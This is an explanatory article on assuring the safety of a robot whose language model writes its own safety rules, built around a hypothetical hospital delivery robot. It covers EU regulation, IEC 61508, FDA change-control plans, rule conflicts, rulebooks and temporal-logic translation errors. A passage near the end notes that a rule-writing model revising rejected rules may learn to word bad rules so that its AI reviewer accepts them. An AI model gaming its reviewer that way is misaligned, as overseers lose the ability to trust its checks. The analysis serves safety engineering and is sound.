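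The Digital Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The provider determines that purpose, and systems intended solely for convenience or efficiency don't qualify. This gives a manufacturer a reason to call G1 a courtesy feature. The relabelling might not work, because the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people. But a slow, expensive approval process will make it more tempting to try.

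### What the standards add

Manufacturers usually show that they meet the law by following harmonised standards. These are European standards that give a presumption of conformity once the EU has published references to them. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until they are, manufacturers may use any adopted under the AI Act.

Part 1 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tools, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. This division supports the design-change view, because an arm that is safe in one cell may be dangerous in another. But the standard excludes healthcare and service robots that the public can reach, so it would not cover the hospital robot.

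IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Safety functions on industrial robots often have to meet SIL 2 or an equivalent. People sometimes claim that the standard bans AI, but the 2010 edition's software tables are narrower than that:

| Technique or measure | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
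|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for correcting faults | no recommendation | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | no recommendation | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |
| Impact analysis after a software change | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Revalidating the complete system after a software change | no recommendation | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |

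A manufacturer may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but it should justify the choice in its safety planning and agree the justification with the assessor. Applying either of the first two rows to G1 requires an analogy, because neither deals with robots that write safety rules. The AI entry concerns correcting faults, and dynamic reconfiguration means moving software functions onto the remaining hardware after part of the system fails.

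The last two rows apply more directly. If G1 becomes part of the safety software, adding it is a software change, and someone should work out which other functions it affects before the robot starts using it. In the rear sensor example, this impact analysis would be expected to cover whether G1 makes the robot reverse more often. At SIL 3 and 4, the standard also highly recommends revalidating the whole system, which would be impractical if the robot wrote a new rule every week.

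ISO and IEC have been preparing a more specific document on functional safety and AI systems, TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025. It follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that separates AI used within a safety function from AI used to develop one. The hospital robot doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its language model resembles a development tool because it writes G1 but doesn't enforce it, yet it writes the rule after the robot has gone into service. A technical specification doesn't give a presumption of conformity under EU law unless the EU adopts its content through a harmonised standard or a common specification.

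### Approving a kind of change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan still needs the usual review.

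The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides such a plan into three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan can cover automatic changes and changes that differ between sites, so the approach could in principle apply to a robot that adapts to its hospital.

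Under US law, the FDA may approve a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without any of the changes. A manufacturer therefore can't sell an unsafe device on the promise that it will learn to be safe. This condition matters for the debate over fixed lists because, applied to robots, it would require B1 and B2 to be good enough without any later rules.

A robot that carries specimens along a corridor is probably not a medical device, so its manufacturer couldn't use the FDA's procedure. It could still write the same kind of plan and submit it to a notified body as part of the robot's technical documentation. For G1, the plan might look like this, with invented figures:

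| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | The software may set one number, the minimum distance when driving past a person, to between 0.8 and 1.5 metres in steps of 0.1. The limit does not apply during a handover. |
| Changes outside the plan | Any change to B1, B2, the robot's permitted areas or its sensors, and any rule of another kind |
| Reason for a change | At least two recorded cases of hard braking near a person, which an engineer has checked |
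| Replay test | The new distance must block no useful action in at least 299 successful deliveries |
| Simulation | The robot must obey B1 and B2 in crowded corridors, during an evacuation and when it has to reverse |
| Trial | One robot uses the new distance for a week on one ward, with someone present who can stop it |
| Release and reversal | A named engineer approves the change for that ward and restores the old distance after any contact with a person or any blocked exit |
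| Benefits and risks | Fewer close passes, but longer routes, more waiting and perhaps more reversing |

The replay test needs 299 deliveries so that a rule that would disrupt one delivery in 100 has just under a 5% chance (`0.99^299`) of going undetected. This assumes the deliveries are typical of the robot's future work.

The plan would not cover G1 as the robot first wrote it, because that version also applies during handovers, but it would cover G2, which sets a distance of 1 metre. The plan allows only eight distances, so an assessor could test all of them before the robot goes on sale. This is a large advantage over approving a process that may write any rule, such as MetaAct's, which often produced different types of rule from identical recordings.

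But the plan is easy to assess because the robot only adjusts a setting that the engineers chose, rather than writing a new rule. To include that setting, the engineers had to realise that passing distance might matter, and if they had realised it earlier, they might have put a distance in the base specification. The plan doesn't cover hazards they left out, such as a drip line stretched across the robot's path. Preapproval is therefore most useful when engineers know what kind of rule the robot needs but don't know the right value for each ward.

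### When approval comes too late

Supporters of learned rules object that a hazard may injure someone while the rule is under review. In the ten replayed deliveries, G2 would have blocked two close passes. At that rate, a robot that makes 20 deliveries a day would have another 120 such passes during a 30-day review. The rate is invented, but if the rule is good, any long delay exposes people to the hazard for longer. Even the plan for G1 includes a week's trial on one robot, during which the others drive past people as before.

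Supporters of approval can reply that the hospital doesn't have to keep using the robot in the same way. It can send the robot through quieter corridors, set a lower speed if the approved design allows it, or take the robot out of service. If a manufacturer has reason to believe that a machine doesn't conform to the law, the Machinery Regulation requires it to correct, withdraw or recall the machine immediately. If an autonomous mobile machine has a remote supervisory function, the Regulation lets the supervisor use it only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor therefore can't use it to approve G2.

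These measures work well when stopping the robot is harmless. If the robot carries urgent blood samples and the hospital no longer has enough porters, taking it out of service may delay a patient's treatment. The hospital then has to compare the risk of an unapproved rule with the risk of having no robot, and the manufacturer and the notified body may both lack the information to do that quickly.

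A compromise would be to let a new restriction take effect at once and expire unless someone approves it within, say, a week. A rule that loosened B1 would still have to wait for approval. This would deal with the visitor who steps backwards today and keep unapproved rules from accumulating. But it assumes that a temporary restriction is safer than none, and G1 might make the robot reverse into someone behind it the day it takes effect.

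## Whether adding a rule always makes the robot safer

Letting a new restriction take effect before anyone reviews it can be proved harmless, but the short proof depends on conditions that a working robot may not meet. The intuition behind it is that a rule that only forbids things gives the robot no new options. G1 permits nothing that B1 and B2 prohibited.

### The proof

Call any complete sequence of steps that the robot could carry out a behaviour. For each rule `r`, let `A(r)` be the set of behaviours that obey it. If the software joins its rules with "and", it allows a behaviour only when that behaviour obeys all of them. For a constraint set C and a new rule g:

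```
A(C)       = the overlap of A(r) for every rule r in C
A(C ∪ {g}) = A(C) ∩ A(g)
           ⊆ A(C)
```

The last line holds because anything in the overlap of two sets is in both. B2 is in C, so every behaviour in `A(C)` obeys it. Every behaviour in `A(C ∪ {g})` is also in `A(C)`, so everything the robot may still do obeys B2. The same is true of any other "never" rule in C. Engineers call such a change a refinement, meaning that every behaviour still allowed was allowed before.

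The argument relies on three assumptions:

- Adding g doesn't change what the older rules mean.
- The software enforces every rule in C.
- The robot always has at least one permitted action left.

Even when all three hold, the proof shows only that the worst behaviour the rules allow can't get worse. The robot can still become less safe, because it carries out only one of the allowed behaviours and a new rule can change which one. Suppose the robot can reach the laboratory by a main corridor, where it bumps into someone once in 1,000 trips, or by a service passage with blind corners, where it does so three times in 1,000 (invented figures). Both routes obey B1 and B2. If G1 closes the main corridor at busy times, the set of allowed behaviours shrinks, but the robot has to use the passage and the risk on those trips triples.

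The assumption about fixed meanings is fairly safe for rules compiled into code. Zhao and colleagues reworded the goals and replayed their guards over 715 recorded actions from the ScienceWorld text simulator. Paraphrases, synonyms, reordered clauses and irrelevant additions changed no blocking decisions, while deliberately changing the meaning produced 22 extra blocks.

A rule stored as a sentence is less stable, because a language model reads it together with the other sentences. Suppose the software adds "keep 1.5 metres from every person, meaning anyone standing or walking". The model might also apply that definition to B1 and stop slowing down for a patient in a wheelchair.

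### A longer list that enforces less

The assumption that the software enforces every rule is false for any system that selects which rules to apply in each scene. Constraint Space, for example, retrains its selection network as the list of rules grows, so the network could learn to leave out rule B1. This is an inference from the design's published update rules, and Wu and colleagues don't report it happening.

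Let `S(t)` be the rules that the network selects and `Ĝ(t)` the Safety Inspector's corrected list. After an approved correction, the software retrains the network with these labels:

```
1 (applies)         every rule in Ĝ(t)
0 (doesn't apply)   every rule in S(t) that is not in Ĝ(t)
no label            every other rule
```

The network selects a rule if its distance `d` is above zero, and converts `d` into a score between 0 and 1, `s = 1/(1 + e^(−d))`. Training adjusts the network to reduce an error whose slope with respect to `d` is `s` minus the label. Suppose B1 has a `d` of 0.2, which gives an `s` of 0.55, so the network selects it. If the Inspector leaves B1 off its list, the label is 0 and the slope is +0.55. On its own, this example pushes `d` down. One large training step or several small ones can take `d` below zero, and the network then stops selecting B1 for that scene. B1 still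 stays on the list of rules, which can only grow.

This can happen even if the Inspector makes no mistake. It might reasonably leave B1 off because the corridor is empty. But the network uses the same weights for every scene, so what it learns there could carry over to a similar corridor with a nurse in a doorway.

B1 may also be hard to bring back into use once the network starts omitting it. B1 gets a positive label only from an approved correction that lists it. If the network omits B1 and the Inspector passes the plan, B1 gets no label, so that episode does nothing to correct the omission. The software also retrains the Inspector on approved corrections, so the Inspector, which should catch the network's omissions, may learn to make the same ones.

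Suppose the robot now selects G1 but not B1. It could pass a nurse at 1.2 metres per second from 1.6 metres away, which obeys G1 and breaks B1. The constraint set has grown, but the robot may now do something that its base specification prohibited.

Wu and colleagues tested the system as it learned from 50 scenes in five batches of ten, measuring its performance on each batch before it learned from that batch. The share of applicable rules that the network selected went from 0% in the first batch to 21%, 46%, 44% and then 23%. They attribute the uneven results to differences in scene difficulty, which is plausible with only ten scenes per batch. The paper doesn't report which rules the network missed, so the results don't show whether any original rules were lost.

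### A corridor with no permitted action

The remaining assumption, that the robot always has a permitted action, fails in an ordinary corridor. Corridor 5 is 2 metres wide, with the emergency exit halfway along. The robot is 60 centimetres wide and a person is about 50. Even if they keep to opposite walls, their centres are only 1.45 metres apart, so G1 forbids the robot from passing anyone.

The robot is level with the exit when a visitor stops 2 metres ahead of it and a porter stops 2 metres behind. Let `y` be the robot's position along the corridor, measured from the middle of the exit, and suppose the robot obstructs the exit if it stops less than 1 metre from that point. G1 lets the robot move half a metre in either direction, so it obstructs the exit wherever it stops within that range.

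| Rules in force | Where the robot may stop | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | at least 1 metre from the middle of the exit | drives 1 metre and waits |
| B1 and G1 | within 0.5 metres of the middle | waits where it is |
| B1, B2 and G1 | nowhere | undefined |

The same conflict appears if the software chooses a position by optimisation, as a safety filter chooses a command. If the robot has to wait for the people to move and should travel as little as possible, the problem is:

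```
choose y to minimise  y²
subject to            |y| ≥ 1      (B2)
                      |y| ≤ 0.5    (G1)
```

No value of `y` satisfies both constraints, so the solver returns an infeasibility error instead of a position. The robot's next action depends on how the engineers handled that error. Most robots probably stop their wheels, which would leave this robot in front of the exit and break B2.

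A guard would fail in the same way. It can block the moves forward and back, but the robot then stands still and the guard has no further action to block.

A restriction on movement can conflict with B2, which is worded as a prohibition but sometimes requires the robot to move. Adding restrictions seems safe because a motionless robot satisfies most "never" rules, such as rules against hitting people or driving too fast.

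The conflict is also hard to find by comparing the rules, because G1 and B2 don't contradict each other. The robot can obey both in an empty corridor. G2, the narrower replacement, causes no conflict even in corridor 5, because it applies only when the robot drives past someone. The robot can therefore move 1 metre towards the visitor and wait there.

### How restrictions add up

Conflicts like this should become more common as the list of rules grows. Zhao and colleagues measured a related effect in ScienceWorld by combining guards that had already passed MetaAct's checks. In the largest combinations, about 33 rules applied at once.

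| Guards in force | Share of actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Each task's own rules | 34.7% |
| Large sets of compatible rules | 44.6% |
| Large sets whose scopes overlap | 51.2% |

When their scopes overlapped, the guards blocked more than half of the agent's actions in 36.7% of episodes. Every combination still compiled without an error, so the compiler gave no warning that the rules had become so restrictive.

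Even before the team combined them, the guards blocked a third of actions, and some of those were presumably the pointless repetitions that guards exist to prevent. The test shows that the rules became more restrictive, but not how much of the extra blocking did harm, because it doesn't separate useful actions from wasted ones. It also took place in a text simulator, where an agent can usually try something else, while a robot between two people in a corridor has fewer alternatives.

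Testing each rule separately won't prevent a set of rules from blocking too many useful actions. MetaAct's replay test accepts a rule that blocks 10% of useful actions, so ten rules that each block a different tenth could all pass and together block every useful action. Replaying the whole set whenever a rule is added would catch this, and it takes little compute because the rules are ordinary code. MetaAct does replay combinations when it builds the rules for a single task, and one thermometer task ended up with 17 rules.

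### Ranking the rules

Replaying the whole set reduces the number of conflicts but can't eliminate them. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes that no system can generally guarantee all its rules under all conditions, so it attaches a penalty to each violation and looks for the plan with the smallest penalties. A review, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), separates problems in which the robot must satisfy a formula from those in which the degree of satisfaction is part of what it optimises. The corridor problem has no solution if B2 and G1 are strict requirements, but it has one if the robot may violate a rule for a penalty.

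The simplest method adds up the penalties for breaking rules, with a weight for each rule. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, computer scientist Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn objects that this method treats safety as one more factor to trade off. If the weight on fast delivery is high enough, the robot will accept a little more danger to save time.

A rulebook ranks rules instead of weighting them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy developed the idea for self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives an outcome a violation score, which is zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds a car spends above it. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked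 rule. When the rules form a simple ranked list, the robot compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie.

Suppose the hospital ranks B1 first, B2 second and G1 third, and the two people will stand in corridor 5 for a minute. The robot has three choices:

| Choice | B1: speed over the limit (m/s) | B2: time stopped at the exit (s) | G1: missing distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
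| Stay at the exit | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Drive 1 metre towards the visitor at 0.5 m/s and wait | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Squeeze past the visitor at 1 m/s | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

B1 rules out squeezing past, and B2 rules out staying in front of the exit, so the robot drives 1 metre towards the visitor and waits. If the hospital ranked G1 above B2, the robot would stay in front of the exit.

Censi and colleagues call adding a rule a "potentially destructive operation" because it can upset preferences that the rulebook already contains. They prove that those preferences remain intact if the new rule ranks below all the others. In a ranked list, this is because the robot uses the bottom rule only when two outcomes tie on every rule above it, so the bottom rule can't reverse a decision based on a higher one.

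Leaving the new rule unranked is not enough to preserve the rulebook's preference for moving. A rulebook can leave the order of two rules open, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes such incomparable rules from rules of equal importance. If G1 is added without a ranking against B2, staying is better under one rule and moving under the other, so the rulebook no longer prefers moving and the planner may choose either.

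Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli developed the approach further in a paper in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. According to Iowa State University, the law can set some base priorities and a manufacturer can add others later, provided they stay consistent with the base. For the hospital robot, B1 and B2 would be the base priorities and G1 would rank below them. An assessor could then tell from the ranking alone that G1 will never make the robot block an exit when it could have moved clear.

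The bottom of the list may be too low for G1, however. A real rulebook would probably include efficiency rules, such as "take the shortest route". Two routes are almost never exactly the same length, so a rule ranked below that one would almost never affect the robot's choice. A better position for G1 is below B1 and B2 but above route length, where it can override the robot's preference for a short route but can't reverse a choice that the base safety rules have settled.

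The same problem can arise among the safety rules, because a tiny improvement on B1 outranks any improvement on G1. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) addresses this by giving each rule an acceptable level of risk and counting only the risk above it. The method goes down the list and, at each rule, keeps all the remaining policies that are within the acceptable level or, if there are none, those that exceed it by the least.

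Wongpiromsarn proves that a best policy exists under certain assumptions. One is that risk changes with policy no faster than a known rate, which a hospital would struggle to establish for a crowded ward. She tested the method on an artificial problem and in a simulation of cars merging on a motorway.

A ranking can also be wrong. If the robot writes a rule against driving through drip lines and the software places it below B2, the robot may pull out a patient's line to clear an exit. The software that wrote the rule shouldn't decide alone which harm is worse.

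Censi and colleagues claim that if safety rules rank highest, a car can learn its lower-ranked rules from data "without ever compromising safety". This is true only for hazards that the highest-ranked rules measure. The robot nearly hit the visitor when B1 and B2 were its only rules.

### When stopping is dangerous

Censi and colleagues never treat a situation as infeasible, because a robot has to do something even when every option is bad. Many machines stop in such situations, which works only if stopping is safe.

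On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at darkened junctions or in traffic lanes. According to an account of a public hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

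A cautious check made things worse for Waymo during a major power failure. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo says its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, but Smart Cities Dive reports that the company also acknowledges receiving more requests than it could handle. Waymo designed this check and the cars did not write it, but it has the same appeal as G1. Asking before crossing a junction seems harmless if only one car is considered, although it becomes a hazard when hundreds of cars ask at once.

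Factory engineers face a similar problem when they withdraw a robot's permission to act halfway through a movement. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping midway can create risks of its own, and recommends that engineers approve an exit state for each action in advance. An exit state is the condition in which the machine should end up when it can't continue. For the hospital robot, the list might look like this:

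| Where the robot is | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Open corridor | Stop |
| In front of an emergency exit | Drive clear at no more than 0.3 metres per second, then stop |
| Lift doorway | Finish entering or leaving, then stop |
| Handover with the drawer open | Stay still until someone closes the drawer |

Generated rules must not apply to these manoeuvres. If G1 can block the drive away from the emergency exit, the robot is stuck again. Only the base specification should constrain the manoeuvres, and assessors should approve them along with it. Gill-Lakhowal also suggests testing the machine by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what it does with the approved plan. The hospital could do the same by making the rules infeasible at random points in a simulated delivery.

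### Checks before a rule takes effect

A consistency check tests whether at least one behaviour obeys all the rules together. Like VASO's compatibility check, it proves little unless the model includes people. Even then, G1 and B2 would pass if the corridor were wide enough.

Feasibility needs a stronger check, because the robot must have a permitted action in every state it can reach. For a simplified model of the ward, software can calculate the states from which the robot can keep obeying the rules:

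```
W = every state in which all the rules hold
repeat
    remove any state where every action could lead outside W
until nothing changes
```

The check has to cover every state the robot could reach, because the movements of people around it can affect where it ends up. If the robot can reach a state outside the final `W`, the new rule may trap it, and the engineers should reject or reword the rule.

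G1 does badly here because the robot can't stop a visitor from walking up to it. Unless the model assumes that people keep their distance, the procedure removes every state where someone could approach. "Don't move closer to anyone within 1.5 metres" is better, because the robot can always obey it by standing still. But even this version conflicts with B2 in corridor 5. The check would show that the robot has to stay out of the corridor when people are around, or that the rule needs an exception for clearing the exit.

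The number of states grows quickly with the number of people, so engineers would probably have to rely on simulated samples for a busy ward. These samples can reveal a trap but can't prove that there are none.

Protecting the base rules from deselection is easier. The software can enforce all of them all the time and use its selection model only for the generated ones. With B for the base specification:

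```
S(t) = B ∪ select(C(t) \ B)
```

A rule like B1 restricts nothing in an empty corridor, so there is no need to switch it off. The base rules should run as guards, not as text in the planner's instructions. Neither retraining nor any process that deletes rules should alter or remove them. MetaAct, for instance, has a monitor that can retire a rule with a low success rate after four uses, although too few rules reached four uses for it to affect the published results. B2 might have a low success rate if it kept delaying deliveries, even though the hospital needs it in a fire.

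## Whether a generated rule means what it should

A new rule can leave every older rule in force, never trap the robot, and still be the wrong rule. A model checker can't detect this, because it only compares a plan with a formula. If the formula contains "at most 1 metre" where it should contain "at least 1 metre", the model checker may correctly prove that a plan keeps the robot close to people.

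*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, gives a similar condition for formal checks in general. Their guarantees hold only when the criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about how things move accurately represent the task. Kim and colleagues use the term "semantic safety" for problems such as a misidentified goal or a missing constraint, which can make an otherwise plausible action unsafe.

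### Four kinds of error

To turn a near miss into a working rule, software has to identify the hazard, write a formula or code, connect its terms to the sensors, and decide when the rule applies. It can go wrong at any of these steps, as the hospital robot might after its near miss with the visitor who stepped backwards:

| Error | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The floor happened to be wet, so the software writes "do not drive on wet floors". | The robot passes the next visitor just as closely on a dry floor. |
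| Translation | The software writes G2, the rule about passing people, with "if" and "then" swapped. | The rule allows close passes and forbids driving in an empty corridor. |
| Grounding | G2 is correct, but the camera software doesn't recognise a patient under a blanket on a trolley as a person. | The robot passes the patient at 30 centimetres. |
| Scope | The software writes G1, which applies during handovers as well as on the move. | A nurse can't collect the specimen. |

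A model checker could prove that a plan obeys any of these rules. The translation error looks like this:

```
intended:  G(passing_person -> gap_at_least_1m)
swapped:   G(gap_at_least_1m -> passing_person)
```

When the robot passes someone at 60 centimetres, `gap_at_least_1m` is false, so the swapped rule holds and allows the pass. In an empty corridor, `gap_at_least_1m` is true because nobody is within a metre, but the robot isn't passing anyone, so it breaks the rule.

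A rule's scope can also be too narrow. Constraint Space's selection network, for example, often left out rules that applied. Sometimes the English sentence leaves the scope unclear. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that "while avoiding A" may apply to one part of a task or to all of it. If someone tells the robot to collect a specimen and take it to the laboratory while avoiding ward 3, it is unclear whether the robot may cross ward 3 on the way to the specimen.

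### How often translation fails

Most measurements concern the translation step, because researchers can compare a formula with a known correct answer. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tests the logic on its own by replacing each phrase about the world with a placeholder, as in "prop_1 must keep holding until prop_2 holds infinitely often". It also tests the full task, in which a system must ground each phrase by linking it to a simulated world, for example by matching "long chair" to an object labelled `bench`.

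In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of logic. They generated 1,475 formulas, described each in four ways, and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. They also turned some formulas into instructions for a two-wheeled robot moving among coloured regions. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested a specialised translation system against older general-purpose models.

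| Test | Model or system | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues, logic only | Small model trained for the task | 100% |
| English and colleagues, logic and grounding | Best combination of components | 46–60% |
| Bayat and colleagues, logic only | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| Bayat and colleagues, logic only | GPT-5.5 | 67% |
| Bayat and colleagues, robot instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
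| *NeuroNL2LTL*, logic and grounding | Its own system | 28% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL*, logic and grounding | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% |

The 100% and 69% results are compatible. English and colleagues built their sentences from 43 templates, and the winning model had special training. Bayat and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 897 distinct formulas, some with dozens of operators. When they tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the earlier templates, it got 76% right.

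These rates probably overstate the risk for a rule as short as G1. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as formulas became more complex, even after they controlled for sentence length. Most of the hospital's rules have only one or two conditions. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reported near-perfect results on most of its requirements, particularly those that divided clearly into a trigger, a response and a time span.

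But on one requirement in that study, the models often wrote the "if-then" in the wrong direction, as in the swapped version of G2. Two other studies found errors that would be just as easy to overlook:

- GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple negation when it meant "until a condition occurs", according to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025). Suppose the robot must stay out of a room unless a nurse calls it. Under the wrong reading, it might have to leave as soon as the call ends.
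- The system in *ReasonSTL* (2026) moved an implication outside the "always" that should have contained it. In G2, that could produce `passing_person -> G(gap_at_least_1m)`, which applies only if the robot is passing someone at the very first step.

Some of the measured errors come from the tests themselves. *ReasonSTL* reports mistakes in its benchmark's reference answers, and Bayat and colleagues had to rewrite 29.3% of their machine-written paraphrases. The corrections raised the models' average score by about 10 percentage points.

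Automatic checks on the finished formula catch few errors of meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of the formulas were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. So at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed these checks had the wrong meaning.

Bayat and colleagues also built controllers for the robot instructions that Claude had correctly translated into formulas. A suitable controller existed for 97% of the instructions their software could handle, and every controller obeyed its formula. The same method would also guarantee that a controller obeys an incorrect formula, as long as a controller could satisfy it.

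### A correct rule in an uncertain world

A robot can also break a rule that people wrote and translated correctly. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, using the Legislated Planner, a system from Cognizant AI Lab. The lab says in *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) that people write the laws and the software applies them before the robot acts.

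The experiment took place entirely in simulation. A robot arm pushed a 9-centimetre cube across a three-by-three grid, and the main rule kept the cube out of the centre cell unless a sign turned green. For each possible push, the software went through these steps:

1. A learned model predicts what will happen, starting from a camera image.
2. A small network reads the cube's predicted position from the model's internal data.
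3. A logic program that handles obligations, permissions and exceptions decides whether that position is legal.
4. The planner discards the push if it is illegal.

The robot obeyed the rules in 64.7% of 400 trials, about six times as often as the same planner without rules. When the robot received exact positions from the simulator, compliance rose to 93%. The logic and the planner were the same in both cases, so errors in perception and prediction account for the difference of 28 percentage points.

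The average position error was 3.1 centimetres, but a centred cube had just over 2 centimetres to spare on each side of its 13.3-centimetre-wide cell. In the worst 1% of actions, the error was at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell.

False readings also made the robot correct violations that hadn't happened. One rule required it to move the cube out of the centre cell if the cube was already there. The software applied this rule 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was somewhere else. The compliance rate doesn't account for these needless corrections. A hospital robot that wrongly detects an emergency exit beside it might keep driving away from a suitable waiting place.

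When the planner added a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube, compliance rose to 88.7% and the robot also completed more tasks, but the margin didn't cover the largest errors. For the hospital robot, a margin around each detected person would help with small position errors. It wouldn't protect the patient under the blanket, because the software would have no position for that patient.

Waldner and colleagues also found that people could reasonably disagree about what "in the centre cell" means. The rule might apply to the cube's centre or to any part of it, and either along its whole path or only where it comes to rest. The team scored the same trials under each definition:

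| What must stay out of the centre cell | Compliance |
|---|---|
| The cube's centre, at rest | 97.8% |
| The cube's centre, along the whole path | 94.8% |
| Every part of the cube, at rest | 83.3% |
| Every part of the cube, along the whole path | 65.5% |

The team didn't rerun the trials, so the table shows how the verdict depends on the definition. A robot planning under another definition might have behaved differently.

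G2 has the same problem, because "1 metre away" could mean the gap between the two bodies or the distance between their centres. The distance between centres is 55 centimetres more than the gap, because it includes half the robot's width and half the person's. The robot passed the visitor with a gap of 60 centimetres, so their centres were 1.15 metres apart. If G2 refers to centres, it permits the near miss it was supposed to prevent. If it refers to the gap, the robot can never pass anyone in corridor 5, where the largest possible gap is 90 centimetres.

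Waldner and colleagues recommend that each rule come with the physical definition its authors intended. If software wrote the rule, someone would first have to choose that definition.

### Who checks the checker

A second model could review each rule, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In Constraint Space, GPT-5.5 describes the scene, plans, and reviews, but a different model, from the Qwen family, serves as the Safety Inspector.

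However, if GPT-5.5 doesn't recognise a drip line in the camera image, the line may be missing from the description, the plan and the review. The Inspector might still detect it, unless retraining on corrections that GPT-5.5 approved has taught it to miss the same things. Wu and colleagues haven't tested how the Inspector performs over long periods of such retraining.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad rules. The share that gets past both is:

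```
P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)
```

If their errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 10% of whatever the first one missed. If their errors coincide, it misses all of them. For 1,000 bad rules, the results are:

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Bad rules that pass both |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 10 (1%) |
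| 50% | 50 (5%) |
| 100% (identical errors) | 100 (10%) |

If the two reviewers make identical errors, the second review adds nothing, even though each reviewer catches 90% of bad rules when tested alone. To measure how often their errors overlap, a hospital would have to give both the same set of deliberately bad rules and count the ones that both miss.

Using a different model as the judge is a sensible precaution. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a judge that isn't among the systems under test, so no model grades its own output. But two models may have learned from much the same text, and both may treat a drip stand as ordinary furniture. Two people can also make the same mistake if they read the same persuasive explanation before looking at the rule.

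Wan and colleagues also warn that a checker becomes less reliable when software searches for something the checker will accept. A rule-writing model that revises each rejected rule is doing a small search of this kind. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of accepting any bad rule, and the model submits three bad versions in turn, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% (`1 − 0.9³`), assuming the three decisions are independent. The risk could be higher if the model learns from the reviewer's comments how to word a bad rule more convincingly.

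### What a run of successes can show

Testing can catch errors that reviewers share, because the robot may still hit a trolley that both of them overlooked. But even a perfect test record leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is `(1 − p)^n`. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

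```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3/n
```

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a perfect record of that length would have less than a 5% chance. The last column below applies the bound to a robot that makes 20 deliveries a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2 a day |
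| 300 | 1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 50 days |

One robot would need 150 days to complete 3,000 deliveries, and the result would apply only to the rules it had during that time. RoboGuard's physical robot carried out none of 35 harmful requests, which gives an upper bound of about 9% on its failure rate.

For the same reason, it is hard to test whether the two reviewers' errors are independent. If a hospital gives them 200 bad rules, the first will miss about 20, and only those 20 can show whether the second tends to miss the same rules. Even if the second catches all 20, the upper bound on its miss rate for such rules is about 15%. That is above the 10% expected if their errors were independent, so the test can't confirm independence.

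The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Replaying recordings of ten deliveries 30 times each gives 300 results, but the evidence comes from only ten deliveries.

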